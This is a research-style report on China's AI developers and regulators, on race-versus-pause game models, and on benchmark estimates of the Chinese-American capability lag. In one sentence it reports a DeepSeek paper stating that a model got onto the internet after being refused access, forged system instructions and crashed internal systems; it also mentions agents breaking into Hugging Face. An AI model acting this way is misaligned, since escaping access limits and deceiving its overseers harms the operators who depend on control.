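# How China's AI Industry and Policy Could Affect Global AI Safety: Research Questions and Evidence

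## China's AI developers, regulators and the questions that matter for safety

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Much of the thinking about how to make these models safe comes from the United States or its allies, and a good deal of it depends on claims about China. For example, American developers could slow down if Chinese developers were far enough behind, and a treaty would be worth having if Beijing kept it. Strict rules at home would achieve little if a Chinese company gave away the same capability without safeguards, the measures (such as refusal training and filters) that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. People tend to state these claims more confidently than the evidence allows, and understanding why requires knowing who builds and who governs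 AI in China.

### The developers

Nine companies develop most of China's frontier AI models: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, reviewed safety disclosures by the same nine and counted 857 models they released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

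The first four are large internet companies that fund AI from other businesses: online shopping and cloud computing at Alibaba, short video at ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), games and messaging at Tencent, and search at Baidu. All four have published some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and kept others closed. Alibaba has switched between open and closed even within its Qwen family, keeping Qwen 3.7 closed and then announcing in July 2026 that Qwen 3.8 would be open, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) newsletter *AI Under Heaven—01*. ByteDance has mostly sold access to its flagship Doubao models. Baidu started releasing open-weight models late, in mid-2025.

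The other five are start-ups, and they usually release their models with open weights. They took this practice largely from DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 made such an impression that nearly every notable Chinese model that year was released openly, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025). DeepSeek grew out of a Hangzhou hedge fund, High-Flyer, and took no outside investment until 2026, when it raised more than $7.4 billion. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about $3 billion himself and kept control by having most other investors pay into a partnership that he manages, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. He also promised investors that the company would keep developing open-source technology.

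Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* (2026) reports that Moonshot's backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile, and that it published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of the GLM models) and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. StepFun, in Shanghai, relies most on public money. Its investors include Tencent and funds of the Shanghai municipal and district governments, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026).

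The Chinese state has less control over AI developers, at least through ownership, than the phrase "China's AI race" suggests. The national AI fund's direct stake in DeepSeek's first round came to about $150 million, some 2 percent of the money raised. The state's share is growing, however, because a second round of nearly $16 billion brought in some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, as The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported. Qian's *China’s AI Landscape* reviewed more than 6,000 company filings with regulators and found that private firms were driving development, with local governments competing to attract them. The state also exerts control through regulation. Moonshot had to move its legal home from offshore to mainland China before regulators would let it list, and The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*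 cites a report that regulators had opened a data-security probe into both Moonshot and DeepSeek.

### The agencies

No single agency governs AI in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has led on AI rules. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, describes the agency as directly under the Communist Party's propaganda department. The agency's first concern has been the content that models produce for the public. Companies must file public-facing models with it before launch.

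Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, a standards committee whose formal field is cybersecurity. It drew up the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2026 under the Cyberspace Administration's supervision, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Frameworks of this kind are guidance and are not legally binding, though commentators abroad often confuse them with binding rules.

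The main job of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is to make the industry grow. It has had its own AI standards committee, with a working group on safety, since December 2024. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), writes research reports and tests models. Companies volunteer for the tests. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes CAICT inviting them to register. The Ministry of Commerce runs export controls. For years that had little to do with AI safety, but it matters now that Beijing has begun to treat advanced models as something it might not want to export.

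The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the best technical skills of any Chinese public body for testing frontier models. It trains its own models (the InternLM family) and runs OpenCompass, a widely used set of tests. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, their account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) point out that the laboratory is in an awkward position because it develops models, does some commercial business, and could end up judging competitors. They found little public evidence that it has legal power to demand to examine a company's model before release.

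These bodies share people as well as tasks. Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's director, chairs TC260's group on AI safety, which first met in March 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists the group's vice-chairs as coming from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state security-testing centre. So a TC260 framework, a CAICT report and a Shanghai laboratory paper that all warn of the same risk may not be independent evidence of official concern. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, is a network of many of the same organisations. When it started in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted how little public reporting there was about it.

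### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, safety is mostly protection against accidents, which in AI includes loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Security is protection against an adversary. In Chinese official usage, the adversary may be a hacker, a foreign state, or anyone who threatens social stability or the Party's hold on power. "AI *anquan*" can refer to protection against any of these threats, so a translator has to choose between "safety" and "security".

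How *anquan* is translated affects how people interpret Chinese commitments on AI. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version rendered as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read it as a sign that developers in both countries agreed on safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project disagreed, and took the Cyberspace Administration's new standards as a better guide to what the signatories meant. Ten of the signatories had contributed to those standards, whose list of *anquan* risks begins with violations of "core socialist values".

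The word *anquan* ("safety" or "security") probably can't show on its own which harms a document is about, because a company can use it both for testing whether a model produces politically forbidden content and for testing whether it helps with malware. It is more useful to look at which harms the document lists, in what order, and what it requires anyone to do about them.

Use of the word is also shifting, though observers disagree on how far. After the 2026 conference, Triolo thought the Chinese debate, which had long used the word for public safety and social stability, was starting to include loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyber or biological attacks. Graylin attended the same conference and reported in the same publication that contacts close to the regulators still defined it as security and control of information, and that loss of control was largely absent from company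 priorities. They were partly talking to different people, as Triolo spent much of his time on the research institutes and Graylin focused on regulators and developers.

### Concordia AI, observer and participant

Anyone who reads about AI safety in China in English will soon be reading Concordia AI. It describes itself| as a Beijing-based social enterprise.

Concordia AI's newsletter, its yearly *State of AI Safety in China* report and its platform for monitoring frontier risks supply many of the counts and test results that outsiders quote. Concordia AI also takes part in the work it describes. It hosts a safety forum at the Shanghai conference, and its staff help to run Track 2 dialogues, in which experts and former officials meet without representing their governments. Its founder, Brian Tse, has advised leading AI companies, according to Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse*. Tse (2025)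 argued in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S* that safety had become a political priority in China and that Americans were wrong to use Chinese indifference as an excuse.

An organisation with that message has a reason to notice signs of Chinese concern, but it has also published contrary findings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, and that most of the coding models the think tank tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Concordia AI's counts are therefore worth using, with some attention to what it chose to count.

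### Six questions and the decisions behind them

Earlier researchers mostly organised the subject by theme. By mid-2025 the usual themes were domestic rules, China's part in international bodies, competition and cooperation with the West, the views of particular scientists and companies, and the inputs to AI such as chips, data and talent. One unresolved dispute was whether Chinese regulation slows the country's developers down or helps them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *China AI Governance* sets out a more practical programme, which is to describe the industry and its governance, find where Chinese and Western policies are similar, and look for possible agreements that officials could use. It also warns that such research remains scarce. Decision-makers need the material organised slightly differently, around questions whose answers would change what they do.

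1. How far behind are Chinese developers, and what sets the gap? The measure is the lag, the time between the first American model to reach a given capability and the first Chinese model to match it. It bears on how much American developers can slow down: Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has argued that they can afford to lose no more time than their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. The cause of the gap matters as well as its size. If it comes from a shortage of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, then export controls on chips can widen it. If Chinese developers narrow it by distillation, training their models on the outputs of stronger ones, chip controls will miss part of the problem.

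2. How dangerous are Chinese models, and how well safeguarded? Companies and governments elsewhere have to decide whether to use them, host them or restrict them, and defenders have to decide how soon to expect attacks that use them. The choice is a live one. In September 2026 Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3, a few months after *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report, had called advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to national security.

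3. Will the best models stay open-weight? Nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, and whoever has the weights can train the safeguards away. The answer therefore affects how much to spend on protections that depend on the developer (monitoring users, closing accounts) and how much on protecting the likely targets. Chinese developers told Graylin in July that they felt no government pressure to close their models, even as newspapers reported that officials were considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones.

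4. What do Chinese rules and companies do about severe risks? Foreign governments need to know whether an international standard could build on what Chinese law already requires. Legislators in Washington need to know whether a rule at home would handicap only their own companies, which is the assumption Tse was attacking.

5. What do China's leaders and experts want and fear? This decides what to propose, and in what words. Graylin expected proposals about loss of control to gain little traction with regulators, and thought joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI more promising. Leaders' wishes also move. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a cycle: Beijing favours growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong. In 2025 technical confidence was rising while the economy was poor, a combination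 that they had not seen since 2017 and that made the next move harder to predict.

6. Would China make and keep an agreement? On this depends whether to negotiate at all, and how much verification to insist on. The doubt runs in both directions, since the Chinese participants whom Graylin met said they were willing to cooperate but did not expect the United States to honour a deal.

The answers to these questions depend on each other. If Chinese developers are two years behind, American developers could slow down for some time on their own. If the lag is three months, they could do little without an agreement, and the sixth question would matter most. If the best Chinese models remain open, outsiders can at least test them. A decision in Beijing to close them would limit misuse abroad but also leave foreign researchers with much less to examine.

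### Why the evidence is hard to gather

Chinese leaders publish summaries of their meetings and speeches, but the arguments behind them stay in closed archives. Incidents at companies can also stay hidden. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law has no comprehensive duty to tell the public either, but in Colville's view a victim in the United States can go public, as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, did in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into it, while that route is less reliable in China. Z.ai once kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but it took the list down and now says it will publish such findings through state databases. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI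 risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy, says she expects Beijing to withhold information after a major AI incident, as it did with COVID-19. The absence of known Chinese incidents is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred.

The filings that Qian analysed are a good public record, but they have gaps that matter for questions about frontier risk. They list families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, and they omit systems that companies use only internally.

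Terms other than *anquan* also cause translation problems. At the 2026 conference Xi Jinping endorsed a four-character slogan, *kaiyuan kaifang*, "open source and openness". Some newspapers took this as a promise of open-weight models. ASPI traced the phrase to a 2017 policy document, where it seems to mean sharing in a much broader sense. Official English versions of Chinese documents also sometimes differ from the originals, and machine translation doesn't show which words are politically significant.

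Few people interpret China's AI industry and policy for foreigners. Colville wrote China Media Project's criticism of the safety pledge, and later both of the ASPI newsletters. According to an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative staff profile, Kwan Yee Ng manages projects at Concordia AI, holds an Oxford affiliation, writes for the International AI Safety Report and organises Track 2 talks. Everyone relies on these people because they know the field better than almost anyone, but this means a claim that appears in four publications may come from one conversation.

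Many of the sources also have a stake in what they claim. Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip controls harm safety because companies short of compute test less thoroughly. That may well be true, but these developers would also benefit from looser controls. American companies that warn of Chinese progress compete with Chinese developers. Statements against a speaker's own interest are stronger evidence. For example, DeepSeek wrote in a technical paper that one of its models got onto the internet after being refused access, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems.

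## Models of competition and what they say must be known about China

Arguments about racing, pausing or cooperating with China often rest on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game-theoretic models are useful for showing which facts about China would change an American decision, but they cannot establish facts such as how far behind Chinese developers are or what Beijing fears.

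### The race to the precipice

Much of the later work builds on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s and causes a disaster otherwise. The other teams' precautions have no direct effect on the outcome because those teams never finish.

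A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own, in three cases that differ in what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, one in n. Gain and loss balance at

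s = µ/(en)

If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team:

s = Δ/e

If the leader were any more cautious than that, the runner-up would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking. All three formulas are capped at 1. With µ = 1, they give the following chances of disaster.

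| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a higher µ, which means that skill matters more and corner-cutting matters less. Having fewer teams usually helps too, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

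The model is safest when teams don't know who is ahead or by how much, a result that surprised its authors. A team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble, and a leader that doesn't know a rival is close has no special reason to hurry. The present is probably closest to the case in which everyone knows everything, since outsiders can test the models that American and Chinese companies release, though not the ones they keep back. In that case the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity. This complicates any plan that starts with measuring the lag more accurately, because a credible report that Chinese developers are three months behind would give American developers a reason to cut precautions, while a credible report of two years would do the opposite.

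### A choice between racing and pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice that a government might face. Two states compete to build superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant tasks. Each either pauses (s = 1) or races (s = 0.85, a 15 percent risk of catastrophe). The model has four inputs: the capability gap, the winner's advantage W, the cost of catastrophe C relative to the benefit of winning, and the uncertainty σ about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

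Four situations can result. Both states may pause, or both may race. Both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat. Or the leader may pause while the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If the leader pauses, the follower will pause too only when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)] × P − 1

where P is the leader's chance of winning if both do the same thing. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a follower that has drawn level will pause if it thinks catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A follower far behind needs a figure of 4.2, because a sprint while the leader waits is its only real chance. If W falls to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to 0.8 and 2.6.

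In this formula, C is the cost as the follower sees it, so an American planner would need to know how Beijing sees that cost. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, but they cite open letters, American polls, a Biden executive order, and the British safety summit and its successors. None of this evidence isolates the views of China's leaders.

W also depends partly on what people believe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Donald Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and notes that a W this high leaves the least room for agreement. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that the advantage is so large. He asks which capabilities a country would have to lead on, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering.

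### What a pause would cost

A simpler calculation is enough to show how much depends on the lag. The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate. The leader is L months ahead and pauses for P months. The follower normally advances one month's worth of progress per month, but a fraction d of that depends on the leader's outputs, which stop coming. The remaining lead is

L − P(1 − d)

If the leader has a six-month lead and pauses for three months, it resumes three months ahead when none of the follower's progress depends on the leader (d = 0). If half of the follower's progress depends on the leader, the leader resumes 4.5 months ahead.

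| Lead before the pause | 3-month pause, d = 0 | 3-month pause, d = 0.5 | 12-month pause, d = 0 | 12-month pause, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 4.5 | −6 | 0 |
| 12 months | 9 | 10.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 18 months | 15 | 16.5 | 6 | 12 |

A three-month pause does not lose the race in any row. A year-long pause loses it, ties it or leaves a comfortable lead, depending on two disputed facts about Chinese developers.

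ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers lag American ones by six to seven months, and would lag by 13 to 14 if they could not follow American work. Following therefore wins back about half of the lead. This does not mean that d = 0.5, because d is the share of Chinese developers' monthly progress that would stop if the leader stopped. No one seems to have measured d directly. The slowdown would also be gradual, since a follower can go on learning from models already released.

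The effect on the lead also depends on how the leader slows down. If American companies keep building at the same pace but release their models P months later, the follower gets new material later without the leader being slowed, and the lead grows to L + Pd. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that release delays would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. The drawback is that the most capable systems, inside the companies, would advance as fast as before.

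The formula also treats every month as equal, which may soon be badly wrong. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. If that continues, a six-month lead will mean a much larger difference in capability than it did in 2024.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

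In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. In their letter, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they gave as their reason the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, which race models also describe.

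Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and speed limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express, the last step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without the United States losing its lead.

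That is possible only if the lead is long or can be made longer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also backed limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. In the formula, if the measures against distillation work, L rises but d falls towards zero, so a later pause shortens the lead by the full P. If the lead without any following is ChinaTalk's 13 months, a 12-month pause would use up nearly all of it.

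The New Indian Express describes the plan as a case of Subversion, in which the leader slows, assumes that the follower won't, and tries to shut the window with export controls. It objects that in the Leuven model (that of Roussel and colleagues) only a greater fear of catastrophe makes the follower stop. The formula bears this out, since a wider gap raises the follower's threshold. But a wider gap also lowers the follower's chance of winning if it does race, and that is what export controls are for. (China's state press took the proposal as an attempt to hold China back, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* recounts.)

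Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He instead proposed legislation that would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argued that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

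Other proposals depend on China in different ways. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought this useful but easier to game than they would like. It would also restrain only the developers who accepted it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year, and want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. In the table above, a six-month lead is enough for a year's delay only if d is at least one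 half. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which these authors belong, also has a plan for a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years, described in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. L matters much less in a joint pause, which depends instead on whether Beijing would agree and comply.

### The effect of Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced alongside the second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of data. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought the figure slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

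Waiting periods would cause longer delays. Lifland estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it continued this throughout the acceleration, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

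P should therefore be the delay in capability, not the length of the announced pause. A three-day delay is negligible compared with a six-month lead, and since OpenAI and Google did not stop, the American lead may not have shrunk at all. A delay this short gives very little support to either the fear of losing to China or the hope of gaining time for safety research. Any benefit would have to come from the security and alignment improvements that Anthropic said it would make during the six weeks.

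Lifland would go much further and halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate hard. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. If talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. His plan needs a costly signal, an act that a government or company would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. Anthropic's delay is a weak signal. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the news (index funds had to buy that day, which makes the rise harder to interpret).

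### Who the players are

All these models treat a country as one player, or close to it. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation and give the American election cycle as an example of a game inside the game. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, also acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players. Counting the nine Chinese developers and three leading American ones as separate teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, raises the risk in Armstrong's no-information case from 50 to 92 percent. Beijing can hold up a company's stock market listing, but it is unclear whether the government could make nine rivals slow down together, or would know if one of them had not.

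The most common objection to slowing down is that it lets a less careful developer take the lead. In Armstrong's model, no team is careless by temperament, so anyone who makes this objection has to show separately that Chinese developers are more careless, and by how much. Suppose a leader that races is certain to win but runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe (Roussel's figure), and that a pause would remove this risk but give the rival a one-in-three chance of overtaking. The pause would make catastrophe more likely only if the rival's own risk exceeded 45 percent. If the pause only cut the leader's risk to 10 percent, that threshold would fall to 25 percent. These inputs are made up, but the example helps separate concern about safety from concern about who wins, which people usually raise together. Someone who would still oppose the pause if Chinese developers were just as careful is worried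 about who wins, which is reasonable but isn't an argument about safety. And if only one company pauses, the less careful developer that benefits may well be American.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence from the premises used to justify the race. It grants that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. It argues that a rival would therefore have reason to attack the project before it was finished, that losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it, and that whoever controlled it could overpower their own country's institutions. The paper models this as a trust dilemma in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0.

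With those payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. If the reward for racing alone rises from 2 to 9, that threshold rises to one in two. The argument therefore depends on how Beijing and Washington would value winning alone, and Katzke and Futerman concede that a government might rationally race if it feared its rival's success more than its own failure. Their third danger is also hard to capture in a model that treats each state as one player. If victory would concentrate power in a few hands, the people who expect to hold it may want to race even when their country would be better off not racing.

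In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to deter each other, because a state that made a bid for AI dominance would invite sabotage of its project, by cyberattack or worse. This deterrence requires each side to see what the other is building, knowledge that raises the risk in Armstrong's model. A long lead gives the leader time in the pause example, but Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival with no hope of catching up has the strongest motive to strike. They add that a rival that thinks it can still win may hold off, but only in a race too close to leave anyone time for safety.

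Sabotage also needs a target. A government can more easily threaten a single national project in a known set of data centres than a dozen competing companies, some of which rent computing power abroad. It also could not take back a model whose weights were already public.

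## Capability tests and the gap with American models

The downsides of a pause in AI development depend heavily on how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Researchers estimate this lag by giving both countries' models the same tests. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind, but published estimates range from a couple of weeks to more than a year.

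### From a test score to a number of months

To measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, a researcher first chooses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, or an index that combines several benchmarks. The researcher then finds the first American model and the first Chinese model to reach a given score. The time between the two releases is the lag at that score. Averaging the lag over many scores limits the effect of any one unusual release.

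An index is usually better than a single benchmark because models quickly reach the top of any one test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, explains a common way to build one in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The method, item response theory, comes from the scoring of human exams. Each model has a capability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

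p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results at once. Models therefore don't all have to take the same tests, and a strong model gets little credit for passing easy ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. For example, OpenAI's o1, released on 17 December 2024, scored 142.7. The first Chinese model to beat that score was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, released on 25 July 2025, so the lag at o1's level was a little over seven months.

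| American model | Score | Release | First Chinese model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 142.7 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (145.3), 25 July 2025 | 7.3 months |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.0 | 25 March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (145.3), 25 July 2025 | 4.0 months |
| OpenAI o3 | 146.8 | 16 April 2025 | None by mid-December 2025 | More than 8 months |

The o3 row has no lag yet because no Chinese model has reached that level. An average over completed matches therefore leaves out the slowest ones. At the end of 2025, eight months after o3's release, the best models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all scored about 145.

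Small differences in score can also change the measured lag considerably. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 141.8 in May 2025, less than a point below o1, a difference well within the margin of error. One more point would have reduced the lag at o1's level from 7.3 months to 5.4. Epoch AI found that the lag since 2023 averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It was by far the largest open-weight model at the time, and it performed well enough to restart the argument about whether China had caught up. In its announcement, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot acknowledged that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

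Independent rankings mostly agreed. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the model 57 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of benchmark results. That score was comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and placed the model third in the world. The testing company Vals AI ranked it second, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

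*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, gives the most detailed calculation of K3's lag. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 matched American models that were 1.2 to 1.6 months old. On Epoch's index, it fell between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Comparing trend lines fitted to each country's best models, which smooths out the timing of releases, gave a lag of 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on Epoch's. The Epoch figures rely on the analyst's own preliminary score for K3, calculated from the few results available within days of its launch.

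The indexes disagree because K3's skills were uneven. Tests of agents and short programming tasks make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was good at both. It came first in a human-preference ranking of web-page code, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. The Decoder reported that K3 solved about 39 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. An index with more mathematics would have shown a longer lag.

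Estimates of the gap after K3's release therefore varied widely. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had cut the gap to a couple of weeks, from six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at no less than four months and guessed six. Fedasiuk's figure is hard to defend as a general estimate, since even the index most favorable to K3 shows a gap of more than a month.

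K3 had dropped from third to ninth place by mid-September as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A lag measured on the day of a Chinese release is near its smallest, and the gap grows until the next Chinese release.

Moonshot followed K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers train a model on particular tasks. The company reported a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model also passed GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, along with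 DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

By 27 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points and K3.1 Pro had 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The 47 is not comparable with K3's 57 in July because Artificial Analysis had since changed its tests. K3.1 Pro was still the strongest open-weight model from any country.

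### Government tests and the length of tasks

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), have less reason than a developer to make a model look good, and they use some tests that no developer has seen. In April 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both only a few months old, but CAISI thought it was closer to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

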